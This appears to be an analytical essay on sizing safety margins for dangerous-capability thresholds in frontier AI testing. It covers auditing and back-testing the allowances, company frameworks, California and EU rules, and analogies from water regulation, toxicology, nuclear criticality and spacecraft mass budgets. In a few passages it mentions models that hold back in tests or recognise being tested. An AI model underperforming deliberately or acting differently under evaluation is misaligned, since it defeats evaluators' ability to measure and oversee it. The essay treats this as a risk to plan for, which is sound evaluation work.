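When an allowance is stated as a number, an auditor can trace it to its data and repeat the calculation. Suppose a developer allows 3 points for measurement error, says that this covers 95% of cases, and cites a test on which the model scored 62% over 260 independent tasks. The standard error is about 3 points, so the allowance covers only about 84% of cases, if only errors that make the model look weaker than it is count against it. Covering 95% would take about 5 points. The auditor can find this mistake without knowing anything about biological weapons or hacking.

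For elicitation shortfall, the auditor can rerun some of the developer's experiments and try a method the developer left out. For capability growth, the auditor can check that the trend comes from recent models and that the next full test is still on schedule. The auditor can also recalculate the alert level, but can't verify the assumed correlation between the errors, since nobody has measured it.

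Some allowances rest on opinion. If the 4 expected points for future tools are the average of three employees' guesses, the auditor can confirm the average but not whether the guesses are sound. To judge that, the auditor has to ask who the employees are and how they reasoned, as with a holistic margin.

An auditor of a holistic margin reviews the process and the reasoning. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its own procedure, whether the reviewers had any stake in the release, whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether anything has happened that the developer said would change its mind. Such a review can assess the substance of a decision. METR, for example, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of "very low" risk.

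An auditor who finds the case for good elicitation unconvincing can't easily say whether an overall margin of 20 points should become 22 or 30. If the margin is split into a table of allowances, the auditor can propose raising one allowance from 6 points to 9 and work out the new alert level.

### Comparing an allowance with what happened

An auditor can also check later whether an allowance was large enough, which is called back-testing. Suppose a model scored 62 at release on a test with a threshold of 80, and the developer allowed 6 points for elicitation shortfall and 8 for post-release enhancement. A year later, the auditor looks for the best score anyone has obtained from the same model on the same test and finds 75.

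The extra 13 points could fall under either allowance, so the auditor repeats the test using only methods that were public at release. If the model then scores 70, the elicitation shortfall was at least 8 points and the 6-point allowance was too small. The other 5 points came from methods invented later, which the 8-point allowance covered. The developer should then improve its own testing and has less reason to worry about its forecast of new tools.

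An auditor could also back-test an undivided 20-point margin. The margin held for this model, because the best score of 75 is below 80. But the result would not show that the developer had missed 8 points of existing ability.

The best score is partly luck. If ten teams have equally good methods and each team's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the ten will be about 4.6 points too high on average. The auditor should therefore run the winning method again, preferably on new tasks of the same difficulty. The best score can also be too low. If nobody seriously tried to improve the model, a low score a year later is weak evidence about the allowance.

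Outsiders can't judge a developer's method from one model, because even a sound method will sometimes set an allowance that is too small. If each allowance should be large enough 95% of the time, about one in 20 should fail. If the method were sound and failures were independent, the chance of four or more failures among 20 models would be only 1.6%. But failures may not be independent, since one new technique could cause several at once. A developer may also take years to release 20 models, by which time the earliest results may no longer be relevant.

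Back-testing comes too late to protect anyone from the model being tested. It helps the developer set the next allowance, but only if the developer recorded the first one before release and kept the model and the test available.

### What outsiders can learn from company policies

Most outsiders have to work from published policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve policies would have scored 54%.

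One of SaferAI's criteria covers improvements to a model after training. A company can earn credit by explaining how its tests include such improvements, by stating the size of its margin for improvements made after the tests, or both. In effect, SaferAI is asking for one allowance of a stated size, with the size justified by forecasts based on past progress and taking into account that reasoning models gain more from extra computation.

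| Score for handling post-training improvements | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| 25% | Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, xAI |

Anthropic and Microsoft tied for the highest score with different commitments, which a reader could not tell from the scores alone. Anthropic's policy at the time, version 2.2, included a margin for widely accessible improvements, but SaferAI marked it down for not explaining why it ignored other kinds. Microsoft instead promised to retest its models at least every six months.

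The criterion also makes up only 0.75% of the overall score under SaferAI's weights, so a company could rank highly while leaving almost no margin. Rankings depend on the choice of criteria too. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

SaferAI acknowledges that it scored companies on whether their written material contained a commitment, without assessing the commitment's quality or what the companies do in practice. Under this method, a company that published a table of guessed allowances would probably score higher than one that set a careful margin and described it in a sentence.

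Published figures make it easier to notice when a company changes its standard. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy described a threshold for AI research as a substantial acceleration in progress, such as a doubling, relative to the 2020 to 2024 rate. The next version refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Outsiders could have checked progress against the first wording but would have to guess what Google means by the second. SaferAI found no published explanation for this change, so it could not tell whether Google had learned something or relaxed its standard.

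### What access the law gives auditors

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer releasing a frontier model must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which it involved third-party evaluators, even if it involved none. The developer does not have to publish the size of a safety margin.

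An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists removing this requirement among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, argues that without robust outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. A margin that is 5 points too small is unlikely to be one of those cases.

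California passed two more laws on the subject in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models. It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. These laws may produce better auditors, but a developer can still decline to hire one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

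The EU's rules give outsiders more access. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must generally have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, they must generally give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator needs that version for a back-test, because a model that refuses dangerous requests may score far below its real ability.

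Evaluators who can test a model do not automatically learn the size of its margin. An evaluator might raise the model's score by 9 points without knowing whether the developer had allowed for 5 or 15. The AI Office is better placed to compare such a gain with the margin, because the developer reports the details of the margin to it and the Commission can now evaluate models itself.

Voluntary access does not fill the gap. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI do not draw extensively on non-public information, whereas independent auditors in more established industries do. It proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would still work if the company tried to deceive the auditor.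 With such levels, a reader could tell whether an auditor had recalculated an allowance from the raw test results or had only read the developer's summary.

### Why equal allowances can mean unequal caution

Even with full access, an auditor can't compare two developers from their tables alone. Suppose both allow 5 points for elicitation shortfall. One spent three months trying to improve its model's score and gained only 1 point in the last month, so its allowance is probably generous. The other spent two days, so its allowance may be far too small. A careful tester needs a smaller allowance than a careless one, so a larger figure can be a sign of worse testing.

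Developers can also build caution into the test. Suppose two developers both set their threshold at 60% of the same tasks. The first gives the model one attempt at each task and keeps a margin of 15 points, so it acts at 45%. The second has no stated margin, but counts a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would score about 20% on the first test and 89% on the second, so only the developer with no stated margin would apply safeguards.

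The thresholds may differ as well. One company might set its threshold at helping a novice make a known weapon, and another at helping an expert design a new one. If both act 15 points early, the second will still let its models become much more capable before it acts.

Separate allowances can help an auditor find such differences, because a developer that has to justify its 5 points for elicitation must describe how it tested. But the auditor needs that description as much as the number, and a developer that uses a holistic margin could provide the description too.

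### Stated margins in water-pollution limits

US regulators have long had a choice between stated and unstated margins. Under the Clean Water Act, states give polluted waters a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the maximum amount of a pollutant that a lake or river can receive each day and still meet its quality standards. The Minnesota Pollution Control Agency explains that each TMDL must include a margin of safety to account for any lack of knowledge about how discharge limits affect water quality. The margin can be explicit or implicit.

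*Approaches to Defining TMDL Margins of Safety* distinguishes explicit margins from implicit ones. A regulator using an explicit margin sets aside a separate amount of pollution that nobody may release, while one using an implicit margin makes conservative assumptions in its calculations and describes them without saying how much protection they add.

Suppose a lake can take 100 kilograms of phosphorus a day. One state sets aside 10 kilograms as an explicit margin and divides the other 90 among farms, factories and sewage plants. Another assumes unusually dry weather, calculates that the lake can take only 90 kilograms, and divides all of it. The total limit on these sources is the same in both states, but a table of explicit margins would show 10% for the first state and nothing for the second.

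In 2001, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that EPA stop letting regulators choose these margins arbitrarily and require them to base each one on an analysis of uncertainty.

Regulators mostly did not follow this advice. Nunoo and colleagues (2020), in *Margin of Safety in TMDLs*, used language-processing software to review limits approved between 2002 and 2016. The most common explicit margin was 10% of the amount a water body could take, and 84% of the explicit margins did not come from any method of estimating uncertainty. Margins tended to be larger for lakes and for waters that regulators wanted to protect for aquatic life. Camacho, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *A framework for uncertainty and risk analysis in Total Maximum Daily Load applications*, describe the margins as often subjective and even arbitrary.

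*Improved Consideration of the Margin of Safety in Total Maximum Daily Load Development*, a paper from 2004, gives three reasons why regulators found it hard to set margins better. They had little experience of measuring uncertainty. No policy specified how much protection the margin should provide. Where data were poor, a proper calculation could give a margin too large to put into practice. AI developers face all three problems, and the last may be the most serious. A developer that calculates a 40-point margin for a threshold of 80 will be tempted to replace it with a round number such as 10.

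A TMDL margin is usually one figure, so this record is evidence about the effect of stating a margin, not of splitting it. Because the figures were stated, Nunoo and colleagues could count how many margins were 10% and how many rested on a calculation, which made the arbitrariness easy to measure. But stating the margins did not make them better founded. If every AI developer entered 3 points for post-release enhancement because the others did, their tables would be easy to compare but would not show which developer was more cautious.

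### Replacing defaults with data in toxicology

Toxicologists have gone further and divided a standard margin so that data could replace each part. The margin is the factor of 100 that pesticide regulators also start from, which is 10 for differences between animals and people times 10 for differences among people. *Evolution of chemical-specific adjustment factors (CSAF) based on recent international experience* (2017), a review by experts from a World Health Organization network, explains how toxicologists split each factor of 10 into one part for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and another for how strongly the tissue reacts to it. EPA's children's factor for pyrethroids is split the same way.

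| Source of difference | Default factor | What regulators' data-based factors covered |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and people: absorbing and clearing the chemical | 4.0 | Most of the replacements |
| Animals and people: reaction of the tissue | 2.5 | A few chemicals, with values from 0.1 to 5 |
| Among people: absorbing and clearing the chemical | 3.2 | Very few, such as 2.0 for boron |
| Among people: reaction of the tissue | 3.2 | None |

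The factor of 4 has a physical basis. A 70-kilogram person weighs 280 times as much as a 250-gram rat. The rate at which a body clears a chemical rises roughly with weight to the power of three-quarters, so the person clears it about four times more slowly per kilogram (280 to the power of one-quarter is 4.1).

The reviewers found more than 100 factors based on data, including proposals and some duplicates, but only 34 came from regulators for use in their own assessments. They did not count how many assessments kept all the defaults, so the share that replaced any is unknown. Of the eight organisations that formally answered the reviewers' request for examples, six reported only unsuccessful attempts.

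The replacements were sometimes much larger than the defaults. People clear PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, far more slowly than laboratory animals do. The reviewers used EPA's 2016 assessments to calculate factors of 189 and 196 for this difference, instead of the usual 4. Each of these factors alone exceeds the full default margin of 100, so a regulator who kept that default would have wrongly thought it was being cautious.

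Splitting the factor also lets outsiders see where a regulator is being cautious and ask why. In a 2001 assessment of chloroform, Health Canada used a computer model of the body that implied a factor of 0.44 instead of 4. It went back to 4 for its 2006 drinking-water limit, explaining that the model would have considerably raised the amount allowed in water and that the effects on people were still uncertain. A critic who disagrees can see which part of the margin this decision affects and that the reason was partly one of policy.

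The split also makes some comparisons between regulators easier. *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility*, a paper on chemical risk assessment, shows in a table that EPA uses a default factor of about 10 for differences among people, while California's environmental agency uses 30. Both agencies use a factor of about 3 for how tissue reacts. They differ only in the factor for how people absorb and clear chemicals, where California uses 10 instead of 3 to protect children and people with certain genes.

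Other comparisons can mislead. For vinyl chloride, EPA and Health Canada started from the same harmless dose in rats, 0.13 milligrams per kilogram a day, and used the same measure of exposure in the liver. The implied factor for differences between rats and people is 1.4 in EPA's calculation and 0.6 in Health Canada's. EPA combined data from male and female rats and assumed that people drink 2 litres of water a day, while Health Canada used only females and assumed 1.5 litres. A reader who saw only the factors might think the agencies disagreed about biology, when part of the difference comes from their assumptions about how much water people drink.

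AI developers could likewise find some defaults easier to replace with data than others. They might soon replace a default for measurement error, as toxicologists have often done for how animals and people clear a chemical. An allowance for future inventions could remain a default for decades, like the factor for how strongly different people's tissues react.

### Comparing margins on the same scale

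Separate factors can be compared when they go into the same formula, as they do in the Eurocodes, the common European standards for designing buildings and bridges. Engineers multiply each kind of load by its own partial factor. For ordinary designs, the recommended values are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the structure, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people or snow. Each country can choose different values for many factors, but it publishes them in a national annex. If a beam carries 100 kilonewtons of permanent load and 50 of variable load, engineers using the recommended factors design it for 210 kilonewtons (135 plus 75). In a country that chose 1.2 for permanent loads, they would design it for 195, about 7% less. This comparison is still incomplete, because each country also decides how heavy a snowfall its engineers must plan for, and a low estimate can cancel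 out a cautious factor.

AI developers have no shared formula, but a regulator could compare their caution more directly. It could choose ten existing models of increasing ability and have each developer apply its own test and margin to them. If one developer would have required stronger safeguards from the fourth model onwards and another only from the seventh, the first is more cautious about that type of risk. This comparison would include the caution built into the threshold and the test design. It would work equally well for a developer that sets its margin by overall judgement, provided that the people judging did not know the other developers' answers.

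## Can separate allowances and an overall judgement be combined?

A developer can combine the two by calculating separate allowances where data support them, then using judgement to set a reserve for everything else. Nuclear engineers and spacecraft designers build margins this way. Their experience suggests how to set a reserve. It also suggests that companies press for a smaller reserve and that the separate allowances can turn out far too low.

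### The reserve in nuclear safety

Factories that enrich uranium or make reactor fuel must prevent accidental chain reactions. Engineers measure how close a tank or stack of fuel is to a self-sustaining reaction with a number, k, which is roughly how many new fissions each fission causes. When k is 1 the reaction sustains itself, and below 1 it dies out. Engineers often calculate k by computer, so they need a limit far enough below 1 to allow for errors in the program and its data.

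To find the size of those errors, they run the program on laboratory experiments that just reached a self-sustaining reaction, where the true k is about 1. If the program gives 0.99 on average, it has a bias of −0.01 and could make a dangerous tank look safe. The NRC's *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods*, which the agency published in April 2025, has this formula for the limit L:

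L = 1 + b − u − A − G

Here b is the bias and u is its uncertainty. G covers known gaps, such as a material used in the plant but not in the experiments. A is the administrative margin, a reserve for problems nobody anticipated. If the program overestimates k, engineers normally set b to zero, because the NRC generally gives no credit for an error in the safe direction.

The NRC's 2001 *Guide for Validation of Nuclear Criticality Safety Calculational Methodology* works through an example with 25 experiments. The program's average result was 0.99983, so the bias was about −0.0002. The results had a standard deviation of 0.01056, which the guide multiplies by 2.292 to get an uncertainty of 0.0242. Engineers can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of such results would lie above the average minus this uncertainty. The table adds a typical administrative margin of 0.05 and assumes no known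 gaps.

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Self-sustaining reaction | 1.0000 |
| Bias | −0.0002 |
| Uncertainty in the bias | −0.0242 |
| Administrative margin | −0.0500 |
| Limit | 0.9256 |

The reserve is about twice the two measured terms combined. If an engineer calculates 0.94 for a tank, after allowing for the calculation's random error, the tank fails the limit. With a reserve of 0.02, the limit would be 0.9556 and the tank would pass.

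The 2001 guide reaches 0.9256 differently. It subtracts 0.02 as the reserve and 0.03 because the hypothetical process lies outside the range of the experiments. The limit is the same, but this plant has much less protection against the unexpected, because the 0.03 already covers a known problem.

Even the allowance for known gaps can involve judgement. For a panel containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, the 2025 publication suggests using the change in k that a 10% change in the amount of boron would cause. That 10% is at least five times the uncertainty in the relevant boron data, which is at most 2%. The researchers call the factor of five "purely arbitrary" and say they chose it because it is easy to defend.

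### When the regulator accepts a smaller reserve

The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Interim Staff Guidance Documents For Fuel Cycle Facilities* (2006) tells the agency's reviewers how to judge a proposed reserve. For typical plants that handle low-enriched uranium, reviewers have generally accepted a reserve of 0.05 without a detailed technical justification. The plant must still have tested its program to industry standards, on enough similar experiments, and must not use unusual materials or new technology. A company that wants a smaller reserve has to give reasons. The table lists six that may count in its favour, each with a possible parallel for an AI developer.

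| Reason for a smaller nuclear reserve | Possible parallel in AI |
|---|---|
| The calculation contains extra caution that the plant will dependably keep | Testers give the model more help than any attacker could |
| The experiments are nearly identical to the real process | The test tasks are nearly identical to the dangerous work |
| The company tested its program far more rigorously than the industry norm | Several independent teams tried to raise the score |
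| Errors in the inputs barely change k | Different harnesses and token limits barely change the score |
| Other reliable evidence shows that no chain reaction can start | Novices with the model still fail in realistic trials |
| The smaller reserve applies only to unlikely abnormal conditions | The smaller reserve applies only to an unlikely case, such as theft of a well-guarded model |

Reviewers may require a larger reserve when they find the opposite, such as too few similar experiments or a company that discards more than about 2% of its results as outliers.

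The NRC does not accept a purely statistical argument for a particular reserve. Some companies calculated their limit by two statistical methods and argued that the reserve was large enough because the first method plus the reserve gave a stricter limit than the second. But both methods can omit the same error. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it justified its reserve by showing that two ways of calculating a confidence interval gave similar answers, since a model that holds back in tests would distort both.

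The reserve must be at least 0.02, whatever the argument for a smaller one. The staff based this minimum on experience. Physicists do not generally know the underlying nuclear data to better than 1% or 2%, and people had occasionally discovered computer program errors that changed k by about as much. The staff accept that a larger undiscovered error is possible. Above the minimum, reviewers must use their judgement and record why they accepted or rejected the figure.

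### Spacecraft mass budgets

A rocket can lift only so much, and spacecraft tend to get heavier as engineers work out the details. Designers therefore plan for growth in layers, as described in *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016), a study for the US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Engineers first estimate the mass of the current design, then add a growth allowance for each unit, such as a battery or an electronics box, to get the predicted mass. The project then adds a margin for the whole spacecraft to cover omissions and changes in the detailed requirements. Finally, the customer keeps a reserve for changes outside the original scope.

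Other organisations also keep the layers separate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the growth allowance separately from the contractor's margin. The European Space Agency's *Margin philosophy for science assessment studies* (2012) applies a 20% margin to the mass of the whole spacecraft, excluding propellant.

Suppose a satellite design weighs 1,000 kilograms. The project allows 15% of that mass for growth in the satellite's units and another 15% for the spacecraft as a whole, so the satellite can reach 1,300 kilograms before using any of the customer's reserve. A 2006 standard from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has similar figures, starting with a combined 30%.

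That is often too little. *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs* (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008) found that ten NASA missions gained an average of 43% in mass between the start of preliminary design and launch, with a standard deviation of 19%. If growth is normally distributed with those values, about three in four missions would exceed 30%. The table compares the growth that the AIAA standard roughly allows for by each stage with the average for the ten missions.

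| Stage | Room for growth in the standard | Average growth of ten NASA missions |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review | 9% | 19% |
| Critical design review | 18% | 31% |
| Launch | 29% | 43% |

MacKenzie and Burgess examined 21 US military and intelligence contracts and found that most types of unit also outgrew their own allowances. The standard allows 30% for small electronics boxes, but entirely new boxes grew by 36% on follow-on contracts and by 69% on contracts won in competition, perhaps partly because bidders start with optimistic designs. On some contracts, wiring stayed within its 60% allowance, growing by 43% to 47%. Part of the excess came from changes in requirements, which the unit allowances do not cover. But the extra 15% for the whole satellite was also too small for the worst cases.

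The study also includes 181 boxes that contractors had planned to reuse without new design. Engineers modified most of them, and most of the modified boxes got heavier. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by entering zero for post-release enhancement because it plans no upgrades.

These studies measure growth against a standard rather than the margin each project held. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often projects used up their own margins. The records were still scattered in 2020, when NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* described a new shared database with mass histories from four programmes, including Apollo and the Juno mission to Jupiter. Its researchers recommended expanding the database and expected to be able to get data on about 40 more spacecraft.

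A spacecraft project that runs out of margin may also be able to raise its mass limit by switching to a larger rocket. NASA's STEREO solar mission grew from 211 kilograms in an early concept to 630 kilograms at launch, and flew on a Delta II rocket instead of the Taurus originally planned. An AI developer can raise its capability threshold too, but this doesn't make the model less dangerous.

### Adding a reserve to an AI margin

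In the invented example with a threshold of 80 points, treating the errors as independent gave an alert level of 63.8, so a model scoring 62 passed. If the developer adds a reserve of 6 points, the margin rises from 16.2 to 22.2 and the alert level falls to 57.8, so the same model triggers action.

The developer should add the reserve after combining the allowances. If the 6-point reserve goes under the square root as a fifth spread part, it adds only 2.4 points.

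| Design | Margin | Alert level | Model scoring 60 | Model scoring 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four allowances, no reserve | 16.2 | 63.8 | Passes | Passes |
| Reserve under the square root | 18.6 | 61.4 | Passes | Developer acts |
| Reserve added in full | 22.2 | 57.8 | Developer acts | Developer acts |

Nuclear engineers also keep the reserve for unidentified errors separate from the combined uncertainties. In one version of their formula, they combine the independent uncertainties by root-sum-square and then subtract the whole administrative margin, because nobody can know whether an unidentified error is independent of the others.

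A reserve can also be used up by a problem the developer already knows about. If the errors in the four allowances have a correlation of 0.5, the correct margin before any reserve is about 19.5 points, not 16.2. Correcting the combining rule then takes more than 3 points of the reserve and leaves less than 3 for surprises. If the errors are perfectly correlated, almost nothing is left. In the nuclear formula, doubt of this kind would belong with the known gaps. An AI developer that suspects a correlation of 0.5 should therefore add the 6-point reserve to 19.5, which gives an alert level of 54.5.

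There is no formula for choosing the 6 points, but the NRC's reasoning about its floor suggests an approach. The developer could go through its past assessments and note how far a score had to change for a reason nobody had listed, such as a software fault or a model that recognised the test. If the largest such change was 6 points, a reserve of 6 would have covered every one so far. The next such change could still be larger, especially if the developer has only a few past assessments.

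AI developers also rarely know a model's true ability, whereas nuclear engineers can compare their programs with thousands of experiments in which they know the true k. This is a reason to make the reserve larger relative to the measured allowances, though the nuclear figures can't show how much larger.

### Rules for setting and changing the reserve

If the people who size the allowances also want to release the model, they have a stake in the result, so someone else should set the reserve. In the nuclear case, the company proposes a figure and the regulator has to approve it. In a spacecraft project, the customer holds the last layer of margin, and the contractor cannot count on it for ordinary growth. An AI company could have its board or an outside reviewer choose the figure before seeing the model's score.

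Whoever sets the reserve should also write down what it covers, because people can easily disagree about this later. In 2001, the NRC guide based the size of the nuclear reserve mainly on how strongly k responds to changes in the process and how well operators can control them. The 2006 guidance says that the reserve is only for unknown errors in calculating k, and that it is a common mistake to assume it covers the ability to control the process.

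Better data on a named allowance should usually reduce that allowance but not the reserve. Suppose the developer runs many more test tasks and cuts the spread part for measurement error from 3 points to 1. The four allowances now give a margin of 15.5 points. With the reserve still at 6, the alert level rises from 57.8 to 58.5. The extra tasks provide no information about sources that are not on the list, so they don't justify cutting the reserve as well.

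The reserve may reasonably shrink when a source of uncertainty it covered gets its own allowance. The nuclear industry's standard for fuel outside reactors names 12 sources of uncertainty, and companies may cover any they have not calculated by enlarging the reserve. Once a company calculates one of them, it needs less reserve. Similarly, an AI developer that had added 2 points to its reserve because of a vague worry about test awareness could remove them when it gives test awareness its own allowance, provided that its records show why it added them.

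A floor stops a series of reasonable arguments from reducing the reserve to nothing. The developer might decide never to let the reserve fall below 3 points, whatever the evidence. The total margin also needs a floor, because cuts to the named allowances can shrink it even when the reserve stays the same.

The developer should review the reserve at every full assessment, and immediately if an unlisted source of error turns up. Suppose outside testers find a fault that had lowered a model's score by 4 points. The 6-point reserve covers that error but leaves only 2 points for other unlisted errors. The developer should correct the score, give the fault its own allowance if it could happen again, and consider whether a 6-point reserve is still enough.

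Beech (2013), an engineer at NASA, suggests that these reviews show the current and predicted mass, the changes that could raise or lower it, and the maturity of each figure side by side, preferably on a single sheet. An AI developer could do the same with test points. For instance, the developer could list a rumoured new fine-tuning method as a possible change of 3 points before anyone has enough data to set the size of an allowance for it.

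The spacecraft practice of reducing margins as a design matures does not suit AI models. Under the AIAA standard, engineers reduce their margins from 30% at the start to about 1% at launch. They can do this because they know more about the hardware at each stage, and the design is final by launch. After an AI model is released, by contrast, many more people start looking for ways to improve it. A developer should therefore reduce its reserve only after new evidence, and not because time has passed.

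### Would the reserve be the first thing to go?

Critics can object that no data support the reserve, so a manager who wants a higher alert level will challenge it first. The nuclear industry also calls it "arbitrary margin". The NRC reported considerable interest in reducing the reserve, because it can limit how much material a plant stores and processes. The guidance also drew objections. After receiving substantive comments on an earlier version, the NRC (2005) issued a revised draft for public comment in October 2005.

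The NRC asks for more evidence as the reserve gets smaller. A reserve above 0.05 usually needs only a brief review, a smaller one needs a closer look, and no evidence can justify going below 0.02. The company has to justify any reduction, so a lack of data counts against making one. This is the reverse of the one-way pressure on named allowances.

These rules have limits. Before 2006, reviewers had almost no guidance on the reserve, and they approved significantly different values for different plants. The staff also noticed that companies were asking for smaller reserves while calculating k with more realistic assumptions, which often removed hidden caution. A minimum reserve alone would not have stopped the total margin from shrinking. The guidance also doesn't show how often reviewers turned a company down, so it is better evidence of how to write such rules than of how well they work.

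A reserve might also make people careless. Some spacecraft engineers have worried that designers treat a weight margin as permission to add weight. Similarly, an AI tester who knows that there are 6 spare points may put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities. The nuclear rules discourage this because weak testing can lead to a larger reserve. An AI developer could do the same by adding 2 points to the reserve whenever its testers skip a standard step, such as fine-tuning.

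### Does a reserve count the same caution twice?

The opposite objection is that the margin becomes too large. If the developer has already chosen cautious allowances and a lenient pass rule, a reserve on top may cover the same doubts again. The NRC deals with this by counting both kinds of caution towards one total:

total protection ≥ reserve + caution built into the calculation

For example, a company with a reserve of 0.05 might adopt an assumption that always makes its calculated k at least 0.02 too high. It could then ask for a reserve of 0.03, because the total would still be 0.05. Reviewers count such caution only if it goes beyond the worst credible conditions and the company commits to keeping it for the life of the plant.

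The first condition matters for AI. Suppose a developer counts a task as passed if the model succeeds once in ten tries, and this raises the score by 4 points compared with a single try. If real attackers would get only one try, those 4 points are extra caution, and the developer could subtract them from the reserve as long as the reserve doesn't fall below the floor. If attackers can try as often as they like, the ten-try rule only makes the test realistic, and the reserve should stay as it is.

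A larger margin also causes more alarms. If a developer's next four models score 54, 58, 62 and 66, it acts once without the reserve and three times with it. People may start to ignore the alarm if the extra warnings keep proving false. The nuclear and spacecraft cases are little help here. A nuclear engineer who gets a result above the limit can change the design before construction, whereas an AI developer has already paid to train the model.

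The developer could make the first response less burdensome. A score between 57.8 and 63.8 would trigger more demanding tests, as OpenAI's indicator thresholds can, and a score above 63.8 would trigger stronger safeguards immediately. A model scoring 62 would go without those safeguards during the tests, so the developer would need a deadline, such as 30 days, after which it applies them unless the tests have cleared the model.

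It should also record what each alarm leads to, without concluding too much from a run of alarms that lead to nothing. Even if each alarm independently had a one-in-five chance of being justified, ten in a row would lead to nothing about 11% of the time.
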